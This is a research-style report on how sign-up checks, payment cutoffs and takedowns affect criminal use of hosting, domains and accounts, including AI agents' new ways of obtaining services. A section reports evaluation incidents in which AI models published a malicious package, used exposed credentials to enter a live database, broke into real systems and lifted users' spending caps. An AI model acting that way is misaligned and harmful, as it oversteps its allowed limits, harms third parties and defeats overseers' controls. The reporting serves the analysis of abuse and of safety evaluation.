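Some hosting companies deliberately serve criminals. They are known as "bulletproof" hosts because they traditionally protected customers from takedowns. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down one, MaxiDed, and seized seven years of its records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, used these records to reconstruct MaxiDed's business.

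MaxiDed owned no network. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers from legitimate hosting companies on its website, usually without telling those companies, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Many listings stated which kinds of abuse the merchant would allow. After a customer paid in advance, the merchant rented the server from the legitimate company. If that company shut the server down, the customer lost the rest of the prepaid rent.

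Servers were plentiful. MaxiDed sold servers from 394 legitimate companies, and its customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that openly allowed abuse. Permission to commit abuse was also cheap, with the median dedicated server costing $146 a month with permission and $95 without it.

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and had about $280,000 left after paying for servers, which also had to cover staff, offices and equipment. A 9% rise in the cost of servers would have used up that $280,000 unless MaxiDed had raised its prices. But the owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made $4.4 million and never paid its $399,000 bill, so the owners could have kept MaxiDed going at a loss.

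MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods over the years. WebMoney, an online payment service, brought in 44% of its revenue and Bitcoin 39%. The company moved heavily towards Bitcoin from the end of 2013. PayPal became much harder for it to use in 2015. It added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017 and stopped accepting PayPal in early 2018.

Noroozian and colleagues conclude that putting pressure on WebMoney would have been a good way to disrupt MaxiDed in its early years, but that cryptocurrency made this much harder. Two merchants supplied 89% of the packages that allowed abuse, so removing them would have hurt the platform, but outsiders could not easily have identified them. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers sold, though the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. The remaining options were to raise MaxiDed's costs or to take down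 the whole platform, and a takedown requires slow police work that is hard to repeat.

### Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

MaxiDed could switch to Bitcoin because many of its customers were criminals, who are used to paying that way. The same was true of services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. In 2014 PayPal began closing their accounts, and *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) reports that this disrupted payments at most of the services studied. But closing accounts required constant monitoring and pushed the services towards Bitcoin. According to a later study cited by Noroozian and colleagues, one such service became less profitable after losing its regulated payment channel but still made money from cryptocurrency payments.

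Sellers who take cryptocurrency may still depend on a company to process the payments. Cryptomus, registered in Canada, processed payments for dozens of Russian exchanges and websites selling cybercrime services. In *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering*, Krebs (2026) reports that Cryptomus's volume collapsed after it introduced identity checks. After Canada fined it 176 million Canadian dollars, it launched a parallel service, Heleket, that didn't ask for identification. This looks like displacement to a substitute run by the same operators.

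Britain imposed sanctions on Cryptomus on 8 October 2026, and the company reported through its support channel the same day that it couldn't process transactions. An investigator quoted by Krebs argues that sanctions, unlike fines, can shut down such a business. It's too early to know whether that's true, and the test will be how quickly Cryptomus's customers find another processor.

Criminals also need to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), which covers the Ethereum and TRON networks, argues that illicit funds still pass through a limited number of identifiable exchanges and intermediaries. These may be getting easier to replace. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in 2025, when they handled $16.1 billion.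 But one group can run many wallets, so there may be far fewer independent launderers.

Stablecoins are usually tied to the dollar, so sellers who accept them avoid the risk of Bitcoin's changing price. They made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis reported in The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary crime, because PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* attributes part of the recent rise to a single Russian-linked coin. The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, a means of control that Bitcoin lacks. But the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, warns that weak rules in one country can have effects everywhere (cited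 in Transparency International U.S., 2026).

The findings about banks therefore apply best to shops that sell to the public, because a shopper who wants cheap pills can go elsewhere if a site won't take cards. They apply poorly to services sold to other criminals and to scams that persuade victims to buy cryptocurrency themselves. None of these figures from 2025 and 2026 comes from test purchases like those made from 2010 to 2012, so they can't show how many spam shops still depend on cards.

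### Lawful businesses that lose their accounts

The pressure that works on counterfeiters can also close a lawful business. McCoy and colleagues list pornography and multi-level marketing among the trades that many banks refuse outright or charge much higher fees. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted it of anything. Payment is a good bottleneck because accounts take a long time to replace, but that delay also makes a mistaken cutoff more harmful. ADL's *Bad Gateway* describes extremist websites that may choose to host themselves, but a shop can't process Visa payments on its own.

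Defenders of the complaints procedure can reply that it was narrow, since a brand owner needed evidence from a purchase and could act only against sales of its own products. Levchenko and colleagues suggested a broader measure, in which American card issuers would refuse certain kinds of payment to banks known to serve spammers. They saw a legal basis for blocking payments for regulated drugs, counterfeits and pirated software, but considered herbal products a harder case. They also expected serious political difficulties. Such a block could easily affect honest merchants who used the same banks.

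Even the narrow procedure leaves the decision to companies. A bank facing fines has little reason to defend a small customer, and some of the sales may be legal where the bank is based. Card networks could reduce the harm by telling merchants why their accounts were closed, offering a quick independent appeal, and returning held money if the complaint fails. A short suspension during the appeal would still stop most counterfeit sales, though it could ruin a lawful shop with little cash.

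### Paying and being paid

Criminals have found the ability to receive money from the public much harder to replace than the ability to pay for resources. Levchenko and colleagues could use a new prepaid card for every order, and the PurpleUrchin miners opened cloud accounts with fake or possibly stolen card details. If one registrar or host turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another or pay a reseller in cryptocurrency. But a business that wants to take cards has to persuade a bank to accept responsibility for its refunds and fines, and the bank can hold back part of the business's income for months.

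The gap may have narrowed since 2012. Payment companies now sign up small merchants online, and some account sellers in DomainTools' survey claimed to offer verified Stripe accounts. A criminal who can buy an account for a few dollars may no longer have to wait weeks for one, although the payment company can still delay payouts and close the account when customers complain.

Many phishers never need a merchant account, because they don't sell anything to the public. Stricter checks on who can receive payments would do little to stop them from renting a server and putting up a fake bank page.

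## How AI agents obtain accounts, domains and servers

On 30 April 2026 Stripe and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched a system that lets an AI agent open a hosting account, buy a domain name and put a website online. Previously, agents that write software usually stopped before these steps because a person had to fill in the sign-up form and enter a card number. Agents can also now rent servers and buy domains without opening an account.

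### How the Cloudflare and Stripe system works

The user logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The agent then requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and picks the ones it needs. According to Cloudflare (2026), the user doesn't have to know what the catalogue contains.

When the agent picks a Cloudflare service, Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to give the agent access. If not, Cloudflare opens an account automatically and sends back an API token, a code that works like a password for software. Stripe also supplies a payment token, which Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider.

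A person must still log in to Stripe, accept the terms of service, set up billing and decide whether to accept code changes, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*.

### Who is accountable at each step

| Step | Who carries it out | Whom Cloudflare can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The user | The Stripe account holder |
| Choosing a service | The agent | The Stripe account holder |
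| Opening the account | Cloudflare, relying on Stripe | The holder of the new account |
| Accepting the terms | The user, or the agent for the user | The holder of the new account |
| Paying | Stripe | The owner of the payment method |
| Running the site | The agent | The holder of the new account |

The same person appears under several names in the right-hand column, so accountability depends on how well Stripe knows that person. E2B, which rents out isolated computers for running code, says Stripe can vouch for users because it already knows who they are and how they pay. Stripe is more cautious in its documentation, where it warns platforms not to rely on its checks to meet their own legal duty to identify customers. Those checks, on accounts that businesses open through other platforms, vary with the country, the type of business and the risk. A company that takes payments may have to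 supply a tax number and the names of its owners, while someone who only wants to buy services may have to give much less.

Cloudflare's description of the protocol doesn't mention any indication of how thoroughly Stripe has checked a user. A new Cloudflare account could belong to an established company or to someone with a working inbox and a card, which may be stolen. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a series of thefts that criminals carried out with AI agents.

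Acceptance of the terms of service is another weak point. At launch, Cloudflare said the user had to accept them, but Stripe now documents a setting that accepts a provider's terms without asking the user. A user who had never seen the terms could more easily dispute having agreed to them. PPC Land (2026) calls it an open question who is responsible when an agent buys a service the user didn't want.

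One login now works with more than 60 providers, so if Stripe found that a customer was running phishing sites, it could in principle exclude that customer from all of them at once. Registrars can't do this today, and FUNNULL was able to spread its purchases across several of them. But a criminal who gets one account past Stripe's checks can also use it with every provider, which reduces the effort needed for each domain or server.

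### When another platform takes Stripe's role

Cloudflare will let any platform with signed-in users, such as a company that sells a coding agent, take Stripe's role. The platform makes one request, and Cloudflare opens an account for the user. Cloudflare then depends on whatever the platform knows about that user, which might be only an email address. Cloudflare can choose which platforms to work with, but its launch announcement sets no minimum identity check.

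A platform can also vouch for its users through Stripe, but it currently needs Stripe's approval. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* says that each customer of the platform gets a separate Stripe account, and the customer may have to provide a legal name, a date of birth and a code sent by email. Stripe warns that a contact email alone doesn't establish who owns the account. For some accounts, the platform can skip Stripe's login and phone code if it authenticates the customer itself, but the other checks still apply. Providers can ask for more, but Stripe's example of "verified KYC information" is a verified email address, which is weaker than the identification a bank would require.

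Separate accounts prevent one phisher from making all the platform's other customers lose access. Under ICANN's draft limits, companies that buy domains for many principals through one account face that risk. Stripe also tells platforms to get a user's approval before each purchase, to record who approved it, the price and the spending limit, and not to let the agent contact Stripe's system directly. If platforms follow these instructions, an investigator could trace a domain back to the person who approved buying it.

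The platform doesn't become the legal seller of the provider's services. With Stripe's permission, the platform can charge a card it already holds for a customer. The provider then relies on the platform's login and on a card the platform collected, so a careless platform could weaken both checks.

### Changes and complaints since launch

The Stripe Projects catalogue has grown quickly. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, counted 49 providers after an earlier expansion. The current list includes several sellers of domains and hosting, as well as AgentMail for email and Twilio for phone services. An agent with a funded account can therefore buy email addresses and phone numbers, which other companies use to check new customers, although many sites reject phone numbers that don't come from a SIM card.

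Users can now set a different spending cap for each provider. Stripe enforces each cap separately, so an agent that used 60 paid providers with $100 monthly caps could spend $6,000 a month. Users who want to limit total spending have to divide their budget among the providers.

The complaints that InfoQ collected are mostly about mistakes. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer, warned that an agent repeating a failed request could run up a $400 bill overnight. The default cap should limit such a bill to $100 if only one provider is involved, but it wouldn't keep an agent from buying the wrong domain.

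A spending cap works best if the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps their users had set. Stripe enforces its caps outside the model, which is safer. But the command for changing a cap belongs to the same tool that agents use to buy services, and Stripe describes a way to run it without prompts. Unless Stripe asks the user to confirm, an agent with full access to the tool could presumably raise its own cap.

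Serious phishers already use software to buy thousands of domains at a time, and a $100 cap would cover only 50 at $2 each. Cloudflare and Stripe's system is more likely to help fraudsters who couldn't previously automate their purchases. Neither company's account of the system includes figures on abuse, so it's too early to say how many such people there are.

The spending cap was designed to protect a user from the agent, but a phisher is also a user and can raise it. The cap still limits how much a phisher can charge to a stolen card before anyone notices, but only if raising it requires more than a command.

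### Temporary accounts that a person must claim

Cloudflare also lets agents publish websites before anyone logs in. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explain that agents working in the background get stuck at sign-up pages and may choose another host. An agent that publishes this way receives a link to pass to its user. The site and account disappear after 60 minutes unless someone uses the link to sign in to Cloudflare and claim them.

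According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, a temporary account can hold up to 1,000 files and one small database, and its site has an address under workers.dev, a domain Cloudflare owns. Cloudflare limits how quickly anyone can create these accounts and may reject requests that fail other abuse checks. The agent's computer also has to solve a mathematical puzzle for each account.

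The puzzle probably costs very little. The documentation's example needs 16 million calculations, which would take an ordinary processor perhaps 10 seconds. If a processor rents for five cents an hour, the cost is:

$0.05 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ $0.00014

That is about a hundredth of a cent per account, so the limits on creating accounts and the 60-minute life must deter far more abuse than the puzzle does.

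A one-hour expiry limits phishing because the average attack lasts most of a day, so most victims would find a dead link. A phisher could replace the site every hour, but links already sent would still point to the old address. The rule gives programmers time to check a draft without giving phishers a lasting free page. Other hosts could copy it, although a business that wants a permanent page, such as a café, would have to claim the account.

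Claiming an account doesn't prove much about the person claiming it, since anyone with the link and an ordinary Cloudflare account can do it. Cloudflare could look more closely at sites when someone claims them, because that is when they stop being temporary.

Other companies may soon offer similar sign-ups through auth.md, a standard from the login company WorkOS. It allows an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to vouch for its user, or a user to confirm the agent with a code. An agent can also register anonymously and get wider permissions once a person claims the registration. Cloudflare doesn't support these registrations yet, according to its own *auth.md*. If it starts letting AI companies vouch for their users, they will take over Stripe's role, and Cloudflare will depend on how carefully they identify their subscribers.

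### Domains and servers for stablecoins

Some sellers require neither an account nor a card. *Pay for Domains with a Crypto Wallet* (Bian, 2026) describes how the domain seller Namefi takes payment in the stablecoin USDC. When an agent asks for a domain, Namefi replies with a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and Namefi registers the name. This exchange follows x402, an open standard backed by Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Stripe.

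The wallet approves each payment separately, so Namefi can't charge it again later as a shop could with a stored card. But Bian acknowledges that Namefi's documentation describes no built-in limit on the size of a payment. In practice, payments are limited by the wallet's balance and any approval the owner requires.

Small companies sell servers in a similar way. On Product Hunt, *EQVPS* advertises a server within about 60 seconds "without cards or KYC forms", and *AgentMetal* offers servers to agents with no sign-up. These are the sellers' own descriptions, and both companies may have few customers. Anonymous purchases are older than AI agents. MaxiDed was selling servers for Bitcoin in 2013 through a website designed for people.

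Stablecoin payment protects providers from unpaid bills and reversed card charges, but the provider knows the customer only as a wallet address. If it suspends the domain or server, the customer can easily return with a new address. The exchange that sold the coins may know who bought them, which could help the police later.

Agents can also use wallets linked to an identity, such as those Cloudflare announced in August 2026. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that when an agent arrives "you need to know who sent it" (PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reports that users can choose to remain pseudonymous and that spending limits and lists of approved shops are optional. Users fund the wallet by bank transfer, so a bank should know who they are even if the shop doesn't. Cloudflare also plans to let agents try paid services through x402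 without opening accounts with those services.

### Card schemes and agents that use a person's own accounts

Card companies are adapting their payment systems for agents. Cloudflare began working with Visa and Mastercard in October 2025 on a way for agents to prove their identity when they shop. Analysts quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describe a payment token that carries a record of what the customer intended to buy.

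Two open standards cover purchases by agents. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, created with OpenAI and Meta, defines how an agent completes a purchase and passes on a payment token. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds signed records of the order and payment that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. According to AP2, existing payment systems leave it unclear who is liable for an agent's purchase because their designers assumed that a person would be present.

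These schemes help show whether the principal authorised a purchase, but not whether the principal is honest. A phisher who tells an agent to buy a domain name resembling a bank's has authorised the purchase. The authorisation records might make stolen card numbers harder to use if sellers began refusing agents that couldn't produce one, and they could help investigators find whoever placed the order.

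Consumer agents often use existing accounts instead of opening new ones. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A registrar that receives an order this way can check the account's age and payment history as it would for any customer. This gives providers more information about the customer than any of the newer routes, provided the account still belongs to the person who built up its history.

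| Route | What the provider knows about the customer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | A Stripe account, usually with a payment method | $100 a month per provider by default |
| Cloudflare temporary account | Almost nothing until someone claims it | 60 minutes and small allowances |
| Domain or server for stablecoins | A wallet address | The money in the wallet |
| Agent payment schemes | The payment method and a record of approval | The purchase the customer approved |
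| A person's own account | The account's full history | The provider's usual rules |

### What agents obtained in tests

These services are for agents that someone has connected to an account or a wallet, but researchers have also tested what agents can obtain without that help. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested skills that an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could start servers at cloud companies but struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks.

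In December 2025, the institute reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures cover many kinds of task, so they don't separately measure progress at passing identity checks. The tests also ran in controlled environments, where a simulated provider's checks may be easier or harder to pass than a real one's.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three. Anthropic added the fourth in September, along with a more critical assessment of the models' behaviour.

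In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and the email services the model first tried required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, and several attempts to get money for one failed. It eventually found an email service that didn't require a phone number and that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI's email requirement could therefore stop only users who couldn't get an address from any service it accepted.

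The obstacles delayed the model for a long time. It chose its plan by about its 70th action, used actions 85 to 560 mostly to look for an email address or a phone number, and published the package around action 1,400. Anthropic says each run in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At a steady pace, this model would have taken between 7 and 24 hours to go from the plan to a published package, though some of that time may have gone to problems other than the sign-up checks.

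PyPI's automatic scanners removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. One company's system exposed its passwords to the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. A short wait before new accounts could publish would have given PyPI's scanners time to examine the package before anyone else installed it.

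This is one run of one model, and it probably understates what a criminal's agent could do. Payment stopped this agent, which had no money and was trying to obtain everything itself, but a criminal could give an agent a card or a funded wallet. On the other hand, Anthropic had removed the safeguards it normally applies to its models, and it says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attack.

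The other incidents show that agents may break into systems when they can't reach their intended target. One research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Stricter sign-up checks can't prevent this, just as a registrar's checks can't stop phishers from using hacked sites.

Telling an agent what it may do is also an unreliable substitute for limits at the provider. When Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run and reminded Mythos 5 to leave outside systems alone, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. In a simulation based on the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about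 these results because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

In a similar incident during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. These cases suggest that the strongest models will sometimes work around a barrier that a person would take as a sign to stop.

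### What agents change in the attacker's sum

An agent directly reduces only the attacker's labour cost. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to open an account, at a labour cost of 50 cents, and an agent can do it for two cents.

| Cost of one account (invented figures) | Person | Agent | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account with no other check | $0.50 | $0.02 | 96% |
| Free account with a ten-cent phone code | $0.60 | $0.12 | 80% |
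| The same, with a $5 deposit lost after abuse | $5.60 | $5.12 | 9% |
| Account that needs someone else's identity for $30 | $30.50 | $30.02 | 2% |

If this is right, cheap labour matters most for free services and very little where each account needs a deposit or an identity check. The evidence supports part of this argument, but the table overstates how much labour is left to save, because professionals who abuse the same service thousands of times have already automated most of the work. In 2013, merchants sold Twitter accounts for four cents each, so opening one can hardly have taken more than four cents of labour. PurpleUrchin opened several GitHub accounts a minute without a modern AI agent.

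Agents probably save an attacker more work when the attacker needs to switch services. A programmer has to write a sign-up script for each website and repair it whenever the site changes. Mythos 5 went through one email service after another without being told how each one worked. Its search was slow, but an attacker would need to search only once and could then reuse the result for many accounts.

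This would make displacement easier, because finding another provider and learning to use it is part of what makes switching hard. If an agent can do this work overnight, an identity check at a single registrar will deter fewer phishers than it does now. The check would lose much less of its effect if every registrar they were likely to switch to also applied it.

The cost of an identity is a less reliable barrier than the table suggests. Agents may make it cheaper to steal an identity, even though they don't make it cheaper to get a legitimate one. In the thefts that Constantin describes, the security company Gambit estimated that each scan cost about $25. If the thieves made 1,000 scans (an invented number), each of the 600,000 card records cost them about four cents. Many of those cards may no longer have worked, and a card number alone won't pass a check that asks for a photo ID. But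 a provider that treats a valid card as proof of identity would still have reason to worry.

Deposits deter abuse better than checks that agents make easier to pass, because using an agent doesn't reduce the amount of money required. A criminal who pays with a stolen card risks someone else's money, so the provider should wait until the payment is hard to reverse before granting access. Stablecoin payments avoid that wait. Deposits can also deter abuse by anonymous customers, but they exclude honest people who can't afford them.

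Requiring a waiting period gives more mixed results. An agent can't make an account age faster, and a wait of several days would have outlasted the Mythos 5 run, which ended when its session timed out. But waiting takes almost no labour, and an attacker can let 1,000 accounts age at once, much as the sellers of Twitter accounts did. Some agents can also return to a project over days or weeks, as Banna describes. A waiting period delays an attacker's first income and gives the provider time to investigate, but it won't make each account much more expensive unless the provider also limits how many one customer can open.

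Agents can also help an attacker earn more before a provider reacts, as in the theft of free AI credits. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* now lets businesses accept trial sign-ups from agents, while another Stripe product blocks abusive ones.

Market prices would be a better test of whether agents are making identity checks easier to pass. If they are, verified accounts and phone codes should become cheaper, especially at services that have always been difficult to automate. The Cambridge index could show a fall in code prices. The averages given earlier end in July 2025, before agents could use most of the services described here, so they can serve as a baseline.

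## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eleven cases with recorded outcomes. Most have better evidence about the provider that acted than about abuse as a whole, so the last column separates the two where they differ. "Unknown" means nobody has published a measurement.

| Resource | Friction | Measured effect | Displacement | Criminals' adaptation | Cost to legitimate users | Strength of evidence |
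|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .cn domains, 2009 | Paperwork and a higher price | New spam names almost stopped | To .ru, in similar numbers | Used up old stock for six weeks | Excluded private individuals | Before-and-after study: strong on the move, weak on which change caused it |
| eNom pharmacy domains, 2010–11 | Takedown | 72% gone, against 47% at other registrars | 12% moved to other registrars | One network moved its names early | Unknown | Before-and-after study with a comparison group: moderate |
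| .dk scam shops, 2017–18 | Electronic ID and document checks | Over 3,000 closed; a stricter check then cut 475 to about 50 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Operator's own figures: good for .dk, none for the total |
| Freenom domains, 2023 | End of free supply | From over 31,000 phishing names a month to under 2,000 | Total recovered within about a year | Bought names for a dollar or two | 12.6 million names stopped working in 2024 | Before-and-after counts: strong for Freenom, moderate on displacement |
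| Free web pages, 2022–23 | Takedown | 29% gone, against 78% of ordinary phishing sites | Unknown | Pages that only link to a phishing site | Unknown | Tracking of 31,405 pages: strong on removal, nothing on deterrence |
| Domains at 31 registrars, 2023–24 | Restrictions, contact checks and price | 63% fewer malicious names where restrictions applied | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cross-sectional regression: weak on cause |
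| Free build time, 2021–22 | Card checks; end of free plans | No usable figures | Unknown | One card for many accounts; bad cards | Students without cards lost access | Operators' own accounts: weak |
| Twitter accounts, 2013 | Mass suspension | Price of a working account rose tenfold, then fell to about double | Unknown | Restocked within weeks | Appeals for 0.08% of accounts | Test purchases and market prices: strong but brief |
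| Google accounts, 2014 | Blocks and limits on phone numbers | Prices recovered from a 30–40% fall | To other phone companies | Tried new internet phone services | Probably small | Market prices: fairly strong |
| Merchant accounts, 2010–12 | Complaints to card networks | Most accounts gone within 30 days | Most drug sellers changed banks | False business codes; screening of buyers | Banks refused some lawful trades | Test purchases: strong on accounts, weaker on sales |
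| MaxiDed's payment accounts, 2011–18 | Loss of PayPal | Kept trading until a police raid | To cryptocurrency | 23 payment methods over the years | Unknown | Seized records: strong on income, weak on cause |

The column on legitimate users has the most gaps, because people who give up at a sign-up page rarely appear in data. Rules that rely on customers to describe their own business truthfully may exclude honest customers and favour dishonest ones. According to EFF, a digital rights group, card processors ban online sales of prescription drugs even by regulated pharmacies that ask for a prescription. Unregulated sellers get accounts by lying about what they sell.

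### Protecting one provider and reducing the total

A barrier can clearly protect the provider that adopts it, but it is harder to tell whether it reduces abuse overall, partly because researchers tend to look for displaced abuse in the same kind of resource. Liu and colleagues looked for .cn spammers under other domain endings and found them at .ru. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* describes a move to free web hosts within days of the policy change. Between 14 and 17 December 2009, links to these hosts became 25% more common in spam, and one group of pharmacy spammers seemed to favour LiveJournal, ImageShack and Microsoft's Live Spaces.

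A single large campaign could explain a three-day rise. But if spammers did switch to free hosts, Liu and colleagues' graphs would hardly show it, because they count distinct domains and three hosts would add only three. The two sources also disagree about .cn. Softpedia reports that .cn's share of spam fell below 20% by 17 December, while Liu and colleagues found .cn names in steady use until late January. Both could be right if a few prolific spammers changed their links, which would lower .cn's share of messages without much affecting the number of .cn domains.

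Russia's April 2010 passport rule doesn't seem to have driven spammers off .ru quickly. By August, a third of the distinct domains that the security company M86 saw in spam were under .ru, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

Interisle counts over 180% more phishing attacks in the year to April 2025 than in 2021. It also says that most providers haven't adopted measures to keep criminals out, so the rise doesn't show that such measures would fail if many providers adopted them.

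The best sign of a wider reduction comes from pirated software, where one company complained about each new merchant account that the sellers opened. Most drug sellers found another bank, so Krebs on Security (2012) was too optimistic about drugs when it took the research as evidence that brand owners could already suppress much of the counterfeit trade without new laws. Still, the complaints did enough damage that criminals spent money avoiding them. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors for counterfeiters that built systems to detect test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

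Market prices avoid part of the displacement problem. People who buy fake Google accounts in bulk will usually choose the cheapest method that still works, so when prices rose again after Google blocked certain numbers, the remaining methods must have cost more. This applies only to abuse that needs a Google account. The same study by Thomas and colleagues found Yahoo accounts for $8 per thousand, less than a tenth of the price of the cheapest phone-verified Google accounts, so a spammer who could use either had a much cheaper substitute.

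### Cheap supply and automation

Abuse tends to concentrate where supply is free or heavily discounted and software can do the buying, as with Freenom's domains and free build time. Nosyk and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Korczyński and others, which found 331 times as many phishing domains under endings where names were free as under those where they were not. The now-closed registrar Alpnames made bulk buying especially easy. According to Spamhaus, it offered a free tool that generated random names for customers who had not chosen their own.

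Price and automation don't fully explain why abuse differs between registrars. In the year to April 2025, Interisle counted 97,774 malicious phishing domains at NICENIC, which managed 140,839 generic domain names in total, and 67,913 at Namecheap, which managed 18.7 million. Relative to size, NICENIC had almost 200 times as many, and a difference in price is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

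The INFERMAL data also suggest that the measured features leave out something important. When Nosyk and colleagues compared individual domains, those features explained only 11% of the variation in whether a domain was malicious. Allowing each registrar and each domain ending its own baseline raised this to 47%. Some of the gap may reflect how carefully registrars review orders, which is hard to observe from outside.

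Malicious domains were still concentrated at a small set of registrars and hosts in early 2026. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* describes about 1.5 million domains that at least five security scanners flagged between January and May, most of them at those companies. Stricter rules there would reach a large share of criminal buyers, though the .cn case suggests that many would move elsewhere.

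The pattern is also partly due to how researchers choose their cases, because they rarely write papers about free services that criminals ignore. The cases show that free, automated services can attract heavy abuse, but not how often they do.

### Low-value and high-value abuse

A charge of one dollar per account would end mining that earns two cents a month, but it would do little to stop phishing. After Freenom stopped giving away domain names, phishers paid about that much elsewhere. Some chose far more expensive names, such as usps.bar, a malicious domain in INFERMAL that was on sale for $69.

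Fake accounts fall somewhere in between. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the 27 Twitter merchants made between $127,000 and $459,000. At four cents an account, that is roughly 3 to 11 million accounts. Adding four cents to the cost of each would have wiped out that income unless customers paid more. It isn't clear how much more they would have paid, and nobody recorded how many spammers gave up when a working account briefly cost about 40 cents.

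Even a low-value abuser can afford quite an expensive check if passing it once covers many accounts, as happened with GitLab's card check.

### What an identity check is worth

Denmark and China both ask domain buyers to prove who they are, with very different results. The market in verified accounts offers some evidence that Chinese checks are easier to pass in bulk. DomainTools lists a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts, including some that have apparently passed China's real-name check. The wholesaler advertises automatic delivery at any hour, so it must expect a steady supply of verified accounts. These are a seller's claims about social media accounts, however, and they don't show how criminals get .cn names.

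A good test would be to compare the prices of registrar accounts verified with a Chinese identity card and with Denmark's MitID. If the MitID account cost 50 times as much, or nobody could supply one, that would be better evidence that the MitID check is strong than any description of the procedure.

Phone checks are weak partly because one phone number can pass them at many companies. Anton Dek, who helps run the Cambridge price index, told the University of Cambridge that vendors recover the cost of a SIM card by selling codes for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling codes for hundreds of others. A small company that limits each number to one account prevents reuse on its own site, but a vendor may still sell a code for that site for almost nothing because other sales have already paid for the SIM card.

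### Why fast takedown may or may not deter

Liu and colleagues thought takedown could work if it came before a domain had finished making money. They argued that after that point, spammers have already "priced in" the loss. But in the INFERMAL data, the speed of suspension had almost no relation to where phishers bought their domains. Korczyński and others had also found no correlation between response times and abuse.

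These findings are compatible. Ignoring other costs, an attacker loses money on a domain when

earnings per hour × (hours until listing + hours from listing to suspension) < cost of a replacement

INFERMAL measured only the time from listing to suspension. In the phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues recorded, detection came after about nine hours. If a registrar then took one hour to act, the phisher would have ten hours. If it took almost four and a half hours, like the slowest registrar in INFERMAL's complaint test, the phisher would have about 13 and a half hours. A site earning only 25 cents an hour (an invented figure) would earn back the price of a $2 domain in either case, so the phisher would have little reason to care which registrar was faster.

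Spam shops earn more slowly, so there is more time to interrupt them. A spam domain worked for about six days, so suspending it on the first day would have removed most of its useful life. eNom suspended domains weeks too late.

The two studies also measure different things. If every registrar suspended phishing domains within minutes of the first email, phishers would earn much less. But suspension speed wouldn't predict where they bought their domains, because all registrars would be about equally fast.

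Even a slow takedown of a merchant account can hurt the seller. Complaints took up to 30 days to have an effect, hundreds of times longer than a typical domain suspension takes, but a seller who lost an account might need weeks to replace it. Levchenko and colleagues, quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, thought card issuers could blacklist a bank far faster than sellers could find a new one, and called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

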